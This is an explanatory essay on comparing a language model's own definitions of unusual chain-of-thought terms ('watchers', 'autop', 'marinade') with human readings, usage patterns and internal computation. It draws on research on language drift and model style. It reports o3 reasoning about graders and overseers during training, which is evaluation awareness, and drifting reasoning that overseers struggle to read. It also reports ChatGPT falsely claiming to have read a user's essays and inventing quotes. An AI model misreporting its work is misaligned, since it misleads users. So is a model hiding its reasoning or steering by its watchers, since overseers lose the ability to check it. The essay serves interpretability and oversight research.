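# Checking a language model's definitions of its own terms against how people read them

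## What is compared: definition, human reading, use and internal computation

A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects the contexts in which the token tends to occur. Developers first train the model to predict tokens in enormous collections of human writing, so at that stage its vocabulary is the same as people's.

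Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text before the answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method, left open whether the network is actually reasoning when it writes this text. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the score depends on something a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, observe that such a reward does not constrain the wording of the chain of thought. A model can therefore reach the right answer using words that no longer refer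 to what an English reader thinks they do.

A reader who comes across such a word can ask the model what it meant, and will usually get an answer that looks sensible. How much the reader should believe that answer depends on what they check it against.

### One word, four questions

The word "watchers" is a good test case. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied chains of thought from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model was working through test scenarios, each with a story (for example, an agent keeps a log of measurements and comes under pressure to falsify it). In these traces, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred more often to oversight and feedback mechanisms outside the story as training went on. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot the terms, perhaps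 because "watchers" fits an English sentence well enough that a reader has no reason to question it.

An invented example is "The watchers may compare the two logs, so the numbers should match." One can ask four separate questions about the word in it.

The stated definition is whatever the model gives when someone asks what "watchers" means. Suppose it answers "the people who review my work".

The human reading is what people take the word to mean in the passage. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay about odd reasoning text, gives an interpretation that developed online, that "watchers" apparently means human overseers. The "apparently" is appropriate because this is a guess from context.

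A word's pattern of use is the range of contexts in which the model produces it, together with what it refers to in each. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured something close to this when they tracked how often "watchers" referred to an entity outside the story. Their category covers feedback mechanisms as well as overseers, so an automatic grading script would count. The online gloss is narrower. Establishing a pattern of use still takes interpretation, because a person or program has to classify each passage, but the classifier has many passages to compare and information about what each scenario contained.

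The internal computation is the processing that led the model to produce the token. Different computations could produce the same printed sentence containing "watchers". An internal state may track that something will score the output, and that state may cause the model to use the word. Or "watchers" may be a verbal habit that training strengthened because the word happened to appear in successful attempts, even though it plays no part in reaching the answer.

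These are easy to conflate. *how ai is learning to think in secret* argues that a strange dialect in a model's chain of thought means something to the model, and suggests that one could perhaps prompt the model to translate it. The argument is about internal computation, but the suggestion relies on stated definitions, so moving from one to the other needs separate evidence.

Agreement between two of the four would be more useful if it carried over to the others. It doesn't, and for each pair one can describe a case (all of these are invented) where it fails:

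- Definition and human reading agree on "human overseers", while the model also produces "watchers" where only a test script checks the output. This kind of agreement comes cheap. A model that has learned from human text can guess at an odd word much as a human reader does.
- Definition and use agree: "whatever scores the output" fits every occurrence. Readers go on picturing people. And the model may have arrived at the definition by processing its own finished trace, as any outsider could, in which case the definition is no evidence of how the word got there.
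- Human reading and use agree on the grader, but the model, when asked, defines watchers as programs that monitor files for changes, which is an ordinary sense in software.
- Definition and internal computation agree for this one trace. In other traces the word arises by a different route and refers to a character in the story, and readers miss the difference.
- Human reading and internal computation agree, in that readers picture people and the state behind the word does track people. The model still offers the software definition, and elsewhere it uses the word for scripts.
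- Use and internal computation agree: a single state drives every occurrence and every occurrence refers to the scorer. Readers may not see this, and nothing guarantees that the model can put it into words.

There is also a documented case of the first kind, involving the plainer word "reading". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help her choose among her essays. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered that it would read them the way an editor or agent would. This was nearly a definition of "reading", and it matched hers, but the system was not retrieving the essays. When she grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading them, it said it was and quoted lines she had never written. The definition and the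 human reading agreed closely, but neither described the system's processing. One conversation can't show how often this happens.

The same mistake is possible when the evidence comes from inside the model. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked how positive or negative a text was, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the label invites confirmation bias, because the unit overlaps with what people call sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways nobody has yet worked out. They would rather give it a new word. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts and do not try to prove it. The warning holds without that assumption, since a unit that correlates with a human category on one set of texts may still differ from it on others.

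### Why a speaker's own definition does not settle the matter

If a friend uses a word oddly, you can normally find out what she meant by asking her. But philosophers have found cases where a sincere and competent speaker is wrong about what his own word means.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagined a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, sensations and inner speech, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. There he is not mistaken.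 Burge concludes that the man in the second community lacks our notion of arthritis, so his beliefs have a different content, although everything inside him, described without reference to what his thoughts are about, is the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism, the view that the content of a person's thoughts depends in part on the norms of the society around him.

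If the doctor had asked the first patient to define "arthritis", the patient would presumably have given a definition that allowed it to occur in the thigh. On Burge's view, he would have been wrong about the word, which would have kept its ordinary English meaning. Others reply that the patient has his own concept of arthritis, and that his complaint was true under that concept. Even then, his definition describes his own concept, and a doctor who took the complaint in the ordinary sense would still have misunderstood him.

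Burge's verdict is awkward to apply to "watchers" because it depends on a community whose practice sets the standard for correct use. A model that uses "watchers" for a grading script is misusing the word if English speakers set that standard. If the standard instead comes from the traces produced in one training run, the use is correct, and English readers have to learn what the word means there. Burge's thought experiment doesn't establish which standard applies.

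A slip of the tongue can also separate what a speaker means from what her sentence means. Stone and Stojnić describe a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by accident. The sentence is false, but if asked afterwards, she will truthfully say that she meant cats. Her answer correctly reports what she had in mind, which philosophers call speaker meaning, but not what the sentence means, which they call semantic meaning. Someone who asks a model what it meant by a word should know which of the two the answer is supposed to give.

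Another tradition bases meaning on use. One version, conceptual role semantics, holds that a word's meaning depends on the role its associated concept plays in a person's reasoning and action. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) illustrate this with the word "and" in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Someone means conjunction by "and" if they are disposed to infer the joined claim from two separate claims, and either separate claim from the joined one. A definition adds little here, and they note elsewhere in the paper that most competent speakers could hardly state any of the conventions they follow. If someone stated a wrong rule for "and" but used the word correctly, their use would determine what they meant on this view. A model's stated definition therefore has to match how the model uses the term, and perhaps also its internal computation, since a concept's role in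 reasoning is partly internal.

### The argument that there is nothing to define

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that conceptual roles give a language model's words meaning. They point out that an electrical switch can have exactly the structure of "and" without meaning anything by it. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions, so what models produce is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

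Their case for the first premise starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. The two philosophers expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though every hearer naturally took her to be talking about sports equipment. They conclude that her intention fixed what she said. They extend the point to pronouns and words like "tall", and finally to all words, because marks and sounds could carry any number of conventional meanings and something has to tie a speaker to one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious, as long as her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the equipment, led her to speak. But she cannot define words at will. In Toronto, she cannot say "There is something in the boot" and mean the back of a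 car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her that way. So a speaker's definition can fail even on a theory that gives intentions this much weight.

They support the second premise by describing how models work. The tokenizer splits text by frequency and ignores units of meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language. Models are trained to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment.

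That last step is weaker than it looks. Older systems gave each word one fixed embedding, but as Stone and Stojnić explain, current models go on to compute contextual embeddings, which vary with the surrounding text. One occurrence of "racket" ends up near words like "tennis" and "serve", and another near "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses in this way. The claim about "bat" is therefore true only of the vector that enters the network. However, contextual embeddings don't supply an intention, and they don't answer a further argument from Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same internal settings and outputs as one trained on English, so it seems that nothing in the model depends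 on what the words mean.

Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they reject the first premise instead. The speaker who said "rats" did not intend to use that word, yet it kept its ordinary meaning. On their account, a word carries its conventional meaning if the process that produced it selected an item with the right history of use, and models trained on human text generally meet that condition. They compare these models to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although the program does not intentionally follow the rules. They leave aside whether the model itself means anything.

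This seems right for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" but helps less with "watchers". Stone and Stojnić hold that someone who gives an old spelling a new meaning has coined a new word, as when a pet aardvark is named Napoleon. They also allow that a malfunctioning model's output may contain a different word from the one it appears to contain, or no word at all. So on this theory, "watchers" in a trace could be either the English noun, misapplied, or a homonym, and one would have to study how the model uses it to find out which.

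Researchers can check a definition without settling this dispute, because two of the questions involved don't depend on what the model meant. One is whether the definition predicts how the model uses the term. To test this, a researcher can give the definition "the people who review my work" to someone who has never seen the traces, and ask them to predict which passages will contain "watchers" and what the word will refer to in each scenario. These predictions will be right or wrong whether or not the model intended anything by the word. The test should also work for the imaginary community. Its readers would understand both the definition and the traces in their own language, so a definition that fits the use for us should also fit it for them.

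The other question is whether readers are misled. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people attribute meaning to model outputs by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, and that people often learn something true this way. They call the result ersatz meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader thinks of the animal and learns something true. But a reader can also form a false belief, as Guinzburg did. A safety reviewer who takes "watchers" to mean people may overlook a model that is reasoning about an automatic grader.

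The dispute does affect how to interpret a failed check. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model meant nothing by the term, so a definition that doesn't fit the term's use is a bad prediction of that use, not a false report of what the model meant. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the definition may also be wrong about what an English word means. On either view, whether a definition reflects the model's internal computation is an empirical question, which experiments on introspection have begun to address.

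## How models come to use words in unusual ways

When a model uses a word oddly, either later training changed the usage or the odd usage was already in the text it first learned from, perhaps in a field its readers don't know. The source matters because it affects whether anyone has written down a correct definition for the model to repeat.

### How the reference of "watchers" moved

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could track how the use of "watchers" changed during training because they had checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. These came from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at o3's general abilities, before any safety training. They added "reward" to the three terms and classified each use by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the test prompt's story. The early checkpoints rarely used any of these words. Later checkpoints used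 them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the story.

They conclude that the terms changed meaning during training. For "watchers", the numbers also fit another explanation. Over the same period, the model reasoned more and more about how someone might grade or monitor its work. If "watchers" meant "whoever is watching" all along, the word would have referred to outside overseers more often because the model was reasoning about them more often, much as "the boss" refers to someone new after a person changes jobs. "Aggregator" is harder to explain this way, since few English speakers would call a grader an aggregator.

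Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to find terms such as "scoreboard" by hand. A program can count "scoreboard" in a million traces, but only after a person has read enough traces, alongside the prompts, to suspect that the model uses the word unusually. The words "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in reasoning that has degenerated, are easier to notice. For example, one quoted trace has "(makes illusions)" in the middle of a sentence about reward, which a reader is unlikely to miss.

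o3 used "Redwood" even more loosely. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR, which evaluates new models, had noticed that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly named Redwood Research as the source. In the o3 traces, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and in connection with nearly any mention of deception, evaluation or alignment. They allow that the model may not be mistaken about who is testing it. The name may have become a common noun, as "hoover" did in British English. If so, a model that defined "Redwood" as an AI safety organisation would be giving the standard meaning, which would fit only some of its own uses.

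Odd grammar, on the other hand, can leave a word's meaning unchanged. One trace contains the phrase "Myself want to pass", and readers can still tell who "Myself" refers to. So how strange a word looks is a poor guide to whether it now refers to something else.

### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a quantity. They treat a model π as a probability distribution: for a prompt x, it gives some probability to every possible pair of a chain of thought z and an answer y. Alongside it they put P_HL, the distribution of what people would write in response to the same prompts. Nobody can calculate P_HL, but the definition only needs it to exist:

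LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by dividing the probability that people write a text by the probability that the model does, taking the logarithm, and averaging over all texts people might write, weighted by how often they write them. It is zero if the two distributions match, and grows without limit as the model's probability of producing some text that people do write approaches zero. E_x is an average over human prompts.

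They then compare two ways of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts, and they represent it as a series of checkpoints whose fit to the examples never gets worse. They represent reinforcement learning with verifiable reward as a series of checkpoints π_0, …, π_n whose expected reward R never falls, where a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Writing "sup" for the least upper bound over all such series from a given starting model, they prove three theorems:

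1. For reinforcement learning, sup LD(π_n) = ∞. However large a drift one names, some series of checkpoints exceeds it without losing reward.
2. For supervised fine-tuning, there is a finite γ such that sup LD(π_n) ≤ γ. The size of γ depends on the starting model and on how far the example texts are from human language.
3. For every ε ≥ 0 there is a δ > ε such that the highest R among models with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the highest R among models with LD(π) ≤ ε. Any cap on drift therefore rules out some reward that a looser cap would allow.

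The proof of Theorem 1 uses a model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to earn the reward. This model is mixed with the starting model in ever larger proportions. The reward never drops, because the strange text is followed by good answers, and the drift goes to infinity.

This construction gives no reason to expect a real training algorithm to end up near such a model. Sullivan and Koller accept this, stating that the theorems don't determine how much drift occurs in practice and that some run of supervised fine-tuning could drift further than a run of reinforcement learning on the same task. They also cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. They hypothesise that drift appears when a task is new to the model, because training then has to find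 new behaviour, and new wording comes with it.

Drift in this sense also differs from a change in what words mean. Suppose (both cases are invented) that people answering some prompt would write "The total is 12" half the time and "That makes 12" the other half. A model that writes "The total is 12" 99% of the time and "That makes 12" 1% of the time has a drift of about 1.6, although every word it writes is ordinary English. A second model matches the human distribution exactly, except that in one response out of a hundred it uses "scoreboard" in a way almost no person would. Its drift is only about 0.01, but a reviewer who wants to understand a model's reasoning should worry much more about this one. And a model trained on the texts of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, where English sentences have quite different meanings, could have no drift from English.

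This matters most for Theorem 3. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and because this model gives those zero probability, its drift is infinite even if every chain of thought it writes is flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a task that people usually fail. If a model still writes the faulty reasoning people would write but then gives the right answer, they argue, the reasoning must have come to mean something else. That is possible, but the model might equally be ignoring what it wrote. On tasks that people sometimes solve, it could also write only the good human solutions, which would count as drift but be harmless. They conclude that developers must accept increasing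 drift to keep making progress with this kind of training, but the theorem doesn't establish this if "drift" means words losing their English sense.

### What happened in small models

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning and five times by supervised fine-tuning, with different random seeds, for 30 runs in all. Since they couldn't calculate drift, they measured legibility. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, gave the fragments to three other small models without the original question, and recorded how often these readers predicted the answer the first model went on to give. They then repeated the test with readers from the same family as the first model, trained by the same method with other seeds.

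| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Legibility difference, outside readers | Legibility difference, sibling readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The differences summarise the gap over all the cut-off points, and a negative number means that text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from fine-tuning. The signs stayed the same in comparisons between checkpoints of similar accuracy. Qwen is the exception. The paper's proposed explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, but would carry on and invent further questions after answering. By the paper's estimate, about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new,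 and their text became less legible, as the hypothesis predicts. The paper acknowledges that three models and one dataset are limited evidence.

The measure also has a weakness as a test of word meaning. The readers were language models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and they saw only fragments of each chain of thought. A chain of thought that restates every quantity will be less far through the problem at its halfway point than one that doesn't, so it can score as less legible even if any person could read it. Several of the printed examples from reinforcement learning look like that.

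A few cases look more interesting. In one problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the task is to find how many they have together. A Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 and got 120, which is correct. But 100 is not Lily's total in the ordinary sense, since she made only 50 friends. The model may have been using "Lily's total friends" as a label for a running sum, or it may have made an error that happened to cancel out, and the reward would have been the same in either case.

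Two sibling Llama runs, which began from the same model and used the same problems, were less able to follow each other than two fine-tuned runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. If larger models behave the same way, a glossary derived from one training run may be wrong for another that differs only in its random seed.

### Claudish

Most people who complain about odd AI language are complaining about "Claudish", the nickname for the dense English that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes when it works as a coding agent and reports back to its user. They have never seen a raw chain of thought. *Compile by Training* (2026) lists the features of Claudish: explicit contrasts; metaphors of gates, boundaries and load-bearing structure; and compounds ending in "-shaped" or "-gated". Sullivan and Koller reproduce the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners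 can land", which in plain English is "Only owners can merge."

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a program that translates Claude's wording into plain English and back. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, he says that when he looked closely, many of the words already existed in technical fields he didn't know well. He thinks Claude is distinctive in how often it uses these words and how tightly it packs them together. He has caught himself saying "byte-identical". *Compile by Training* reports that the translator completed 100,747 requests between August 22 and September 2, 2026. People may have used it because they wanted an explanation or because they were curious. Its developers instructed the program to preserve meaning, but the number of completed requests doesn't show whether it did.

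Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured the style more carefully. They collected text from 14 models: 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 school essays. Another model played the user in the conversations and coding sessions. They then counted features of English that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading. These include:

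- pairs of words that never occur together in a large body of reference text
- long distances between grammatically connected words
- three or more nouns in a row
- object relative clauses without "that", as in "the policy you are considering"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- lifeless things doing what normally only people or animals do, as in "this asymmetry bites"

A difficult subject can force a writer into difficult sentences, so the study held the content fixed by using a translation program to put each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model had an easier wording available and didn't use it. For nearly all the frontier and near-frontier models, the originals had more unseen word pairs than the retranslations. The same largely held for nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that".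 Relative clauses with "that" became more common after retranslation, so the models seem to be dropping optional words. Translation programs favour common wording whatever they translate, but text from the older Llama models changed little under the same treatment, so the program can't be responsible for the whole effect.

They also compared the models' writing with human writing, using film subtitles for conversation, a question-and-answer site for coding, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than people did, though the human comparison for inanimate subjects used only the essays. Within the Olmo family, whose developers release versions from several stages of training, the changes under translation grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the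 one trained to reason. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only eight.

Clark and colleagues showed that the text contains more of the features that usually slow people down, but they tested no human readers, so they did not measure how much harder people found it. The style also doesn't require any word to have changed its meaning. For example, "bites" for "causes a problem" is a metaphor that a reader can work out.

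They suspect that training rewards short text. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a reward for accuracy minus a penalty λ for each token. Each sentence had a shorter and a longer form, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". In some runs they added a second penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model's wording. Their formula for the best possible trade-off is

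log [π*(short) / π*(long)] = log [π_ref(short) / π_ref(long)] + λΔ/β

where π_ref is the original model, π* is the best model under both penalties, and Δ is the number of tokens saved. With λ = 0.03, β = 0.04 and one token saved, the odds of the shorter form should roughly double. With β = 0, the formula has no finite solution, and only the length of training limits the change. This is a small, concrete version of the difference between bounded and unbounded drift.

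Without the β penalty, every run with a positive λ chose the short form more than 98% of the time for both constructions with an optional "that", whereas people vary their choice with the context. The shift extended to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure (that)", which the training had not included. Of four unrelated constructions, only the genitive shifted ("the house's roof" instead of "the roof of the house"), and only without the β penalty. So a length penalty can produce compressed English, but outsiders can only guess whether one produced Claudish, because they can't see how Anthropic trains its models.

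### New meaning, leftover habit or inheritance

Researchers disagree about how to interpret odd words in a model's text. Some think that reinforcement learning gives these words new meanings. The o3 terms are the best evidence for this, because several words came to refer to the same sort of thing. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues in which word meanings shifted as small models learned to play reference games with one another. But the reward in those games depended on one model understanding another, whereas in ordinary reasoning training the only reader is the model itself. Jose found that removing illegible passages hurts performance, and Sullivan and Koller infer from this that the model can read them, but text can help a model without meaning anything in particular.

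The sceptical view is that many of these words are leftovers from training, and common training algorithms make this quite likely. GRPO, which Clark and colleagues used, has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. It then applies that score to every token in the attempt. If 4 out of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and so does every word in it, including any that contributed nothing. This usually averages out over many attempts, but a useless word that happens to appear in a few early successes becomes more common, and then appears in more of them.

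Clark and colleagues report a result that looks like this, although they don't present it that way. In the runs with neither penalty, the reward favored neither the short form nor the long one. With some seeds, the model still ended up always using the short form, and with others it never did. If someone had asked a model that always left out "that" why it did so, any reason it gave in terms of meaning would have been false.

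Third, the model may have inherited the word from its base model. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step ("Wait, is that correct?"). Many people took the word as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught models to reflect. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". The models' accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

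Models learned the word from their training data. Of 14 models that did not use it before training on written-out reasoning, 13 began to. In OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of training, its frequency rose from about 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per thousand tokens during a middle stage, when the data included reasoning traces. Developers often take such traces from other models, so a word can pass from one model to another without any person having used it that way.

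Reinforcement learning still changed how models used "Wait" after they had learned it. In OLMo-3's published run, the word's rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens, and the comma after it often disappeared. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 examples, then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens, so that model, at least, didn't need it to reach the higher accuracy.

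But a word that a model inherits can still be informative. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 either a series of correct steps or a copy with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the series with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases, d′, rose from 0.77 to 1.29. It is calculated as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. So "wait" became a better sign of an error, even though it also appeared more often when nothing was wrong. A reader who had learned from an early checkpoint how seriously to take "wait" would have misjudged it in the later one.

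A single explanation for every odd word therefore looks unpromising. "Wait" came from training data, kept its connection with errors, and changed its form under further training. Claudish is probably inherited word by word, if Deng is right, while the compression may come from rewards. "Watchers" is also an ordinary English word, so finding it in the training data would settle little. We still don't know where it acquired its reference to a scoring system. The work on "wait" can't be used to find out, because "wait" doesn't refer to anything and the models studied had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained on English maths.

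Kou and colleagues also asked two language models to judge which sentences in a sample of 60 really revised an earlier step. A panel of human experts judged that the share of such sentences rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, but one of the models judged that it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. Anyone who uses a model to sort thousands of uses of "watchers" would therefore need to check a sample by hand.

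Where a model's use of a word came from affects how well the model can define it. If a model learned "load-bearing" from engineers' writing, its training text contains explanations of the term, and it can give a good definition by repeating them. If "aggregator" acquired a new sense during a single training run, no text explained that sense at the time, so the model would have to work it out from its own traces or from something internal. A later model may have been trained on OpenAI's post about it. If the word is a leftover habit, it has no meaning to report, but the model will probably supply one anyway because it has learned to answer questions.

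## Collecting definitions from models and people and scoring their agreement

To compare a model's definition of a word with how people read it, a researcher needs passages in which the model used the word, the model's definition, readings from people who haven't seen that definition, and a way to score the match. Choices at every step can change the result. The studies below each test part of this procedure, mostly on dictionary words, animal names or words a researcher made up, so applying their results to a term like "watchers" takes some guesswork.

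### Choosing the passages

It's better to draw occurrences of a word at random from everything the model wrote, with some from each kind of task where the word appears, because the passages that make people curious about a word tend to contain its strangest uses. Readers also need the surrounding text, including the prompt. Someone who sees only "The watchers may compare the two logs" can't tell whether the story has a character whose job is to watch.

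The term "autop" shows how much the choice of passages matters. In an online discussion of o3's reasoning, someone asked how the model had learned what the "OpenAI autop grader" was. The phrase looks like the name of a specific program, and the questioner read it that way. They had also tried to get the released version of o3 to explain "autop", with little success.

A researcher who could search o3's traces suggested that "autop" might be the name of a specific grading program o3 had read about in its original training data, or loose shorthand for many things connected with a test harness, the software that runs a model through a task and scores the result. The researcher leaned towards the shorthand explanation because o3 used the term in so many ways. In one trace, "autop-run" meant something like the harness itself. A new count showed that o3 hardly used the term early in its capabilities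 training but used it much more later. As with "watchers", the increase doesn't show which explanation is right, because o3 was also reasoning more about grading by then. The questioner then agreed that the shorthand explanation was simpler and consistent with the transcripts.

A single phrase suggested that "autop" was a proper name, while a wider set of contexts suggested that it meant "things connected with a test harness". The second reading is so broad that it would fit almost any noun in a trace about being tested. To make it a real hypothesis, someone would have to say what o3 would *not* call "autop". The agreement between the two people is also weak evidence, because the questioner had read the researcher's interpretation before accepting it. The researcher's best guess about the origin of the term was AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. Even if that is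 right, o3 may have used the word for something else, since the meanings of words often change.

Readers should give their interpretation before they see anyone else's. The researcher should also use some passages to obtain definitions and keep the rest for scoring, because a definition written to fit particular passages will naturally fit them.

### Asking the model

A model that gets only the question "What does 'watchers' mean?" will probably answer from its general knowledge of English. With stranger words, it may not treat the question as one about meaning. One person gave o3 a string of eight words that clutter its worse chains of thought, including "marinade", "illusions" and "vantage", and told it to think about the phrase until it figured it out. o3 looked for a hidden message by taking the first letters, counting the letters in each word and shifting letters along the alphabet.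 It then started repeating the phrase in its own reasoning, without noticing that this was the phrase it was supposed to explain.

If the question includes a passage, the model can use the context, as a human reader would. A fair comparison therefore requires giving the model and the people the same passages. Asking the question without a passage is still useful, because it shows how the model defines the term without context.

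It also matters whether the question is asked in the original conversation or a new one. METR's researchers saw "marinade" many times in GPT-5's reasoning and could not work out what it meant. One trace contained a reminder to "ensure marinade", followed by a requirement to call a particular OpenAI model. Someone pasted the passage into a new conversation with GPT-5, explained that the word came from GPT-5's own reasoning and appeared there often, and asked what it meant. GPT-5's answer defined "marinade" as its shorthand for a hard requirement. Another person tried something similar several times and got many unrelated suggestions, including "must keep".

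These were informal tests, and the two people may have used different prompts. Still, the first answer is clear, confident and fits the passage well, and a reader would have no sign from it that another attempt might produce a different answer. In a new conversation, GPT-5 has the text of the passage but not the internal activity that produced it, so apart from what it learned in training, it is in the same position as an outside reader. In the original conversation it may have more information, if the system keeps its chain of thought there. But it will also have any explanation it has already given, and may just repeat that. A researcher can ask in both settings and report the answers separately.

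The prompt was also leading, since it described the word as GPT-5's own and implied that the word had a settled meaning. A researcher can check for this by replacing "marinade" with a word the model never used there, such as "gravel", and asking the same question. If the model explains "gravel" with equal confidence, its explanation of "marinade" is poor evidence that it had a meaning in mind.

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher asks 20 times what "watchers" means in a passage, and the model answers "people" 12 times and "a grading program" 8 times. Reporting only "people" as the model's definition would hide how divided the answers were. It is better to record how often the model gives each answer, and to vary the wording of the question in case one phrasing is responsible for the result.

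Asking a language model for a simpler definition can lead it to leave out some of a word's meanings. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define English nouns that have several meanings. ("Bat" is their opening example.) Some prompts just asked for a definition, some asked for one "in simple language", and some told the model to explain the word "like I am 5 years old". The researchers counted an answer as complete if it gave every meaning in the electronic dictionary WordNet, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user meant. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

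| Request | Complete answers | Average share of meanings covered |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 69–84% | 66–77% |
| Definition in simple language | 22–44% | 52–61% |
| Explanation for a five-year-old | 1–16% | 32–40% |

The models could often supply the missing meanings when prompted. When Ellinger and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning", the share of complete answers to the simple-language request rose by 10 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. But GPT-4o mini did 17 points worse on the ordinary request. The researchers did not test the reminder on words with only one meaning, and they acknowledge that it might make those answers needlessly complicated.

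These were dictionary words without any context, and a passage might prevent some of the loss. But a researcher who asks for a short, simple definition of "watchers" may get "people who check my work" and conclude that the model uses the word narrowly, when it left out the grading program only to keep the definition simple. The reminder could cause the opposite error by leading the model to list senses in which it never used the word.

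### Asking people

The most open-ended method is to show people a passage and ask what the word means in it. This can reveal readings that the researcher hadn't thought of. But people are often bad at writing definitions, even of words they understand well, and someone then has to decide which definitions mean the same thing.

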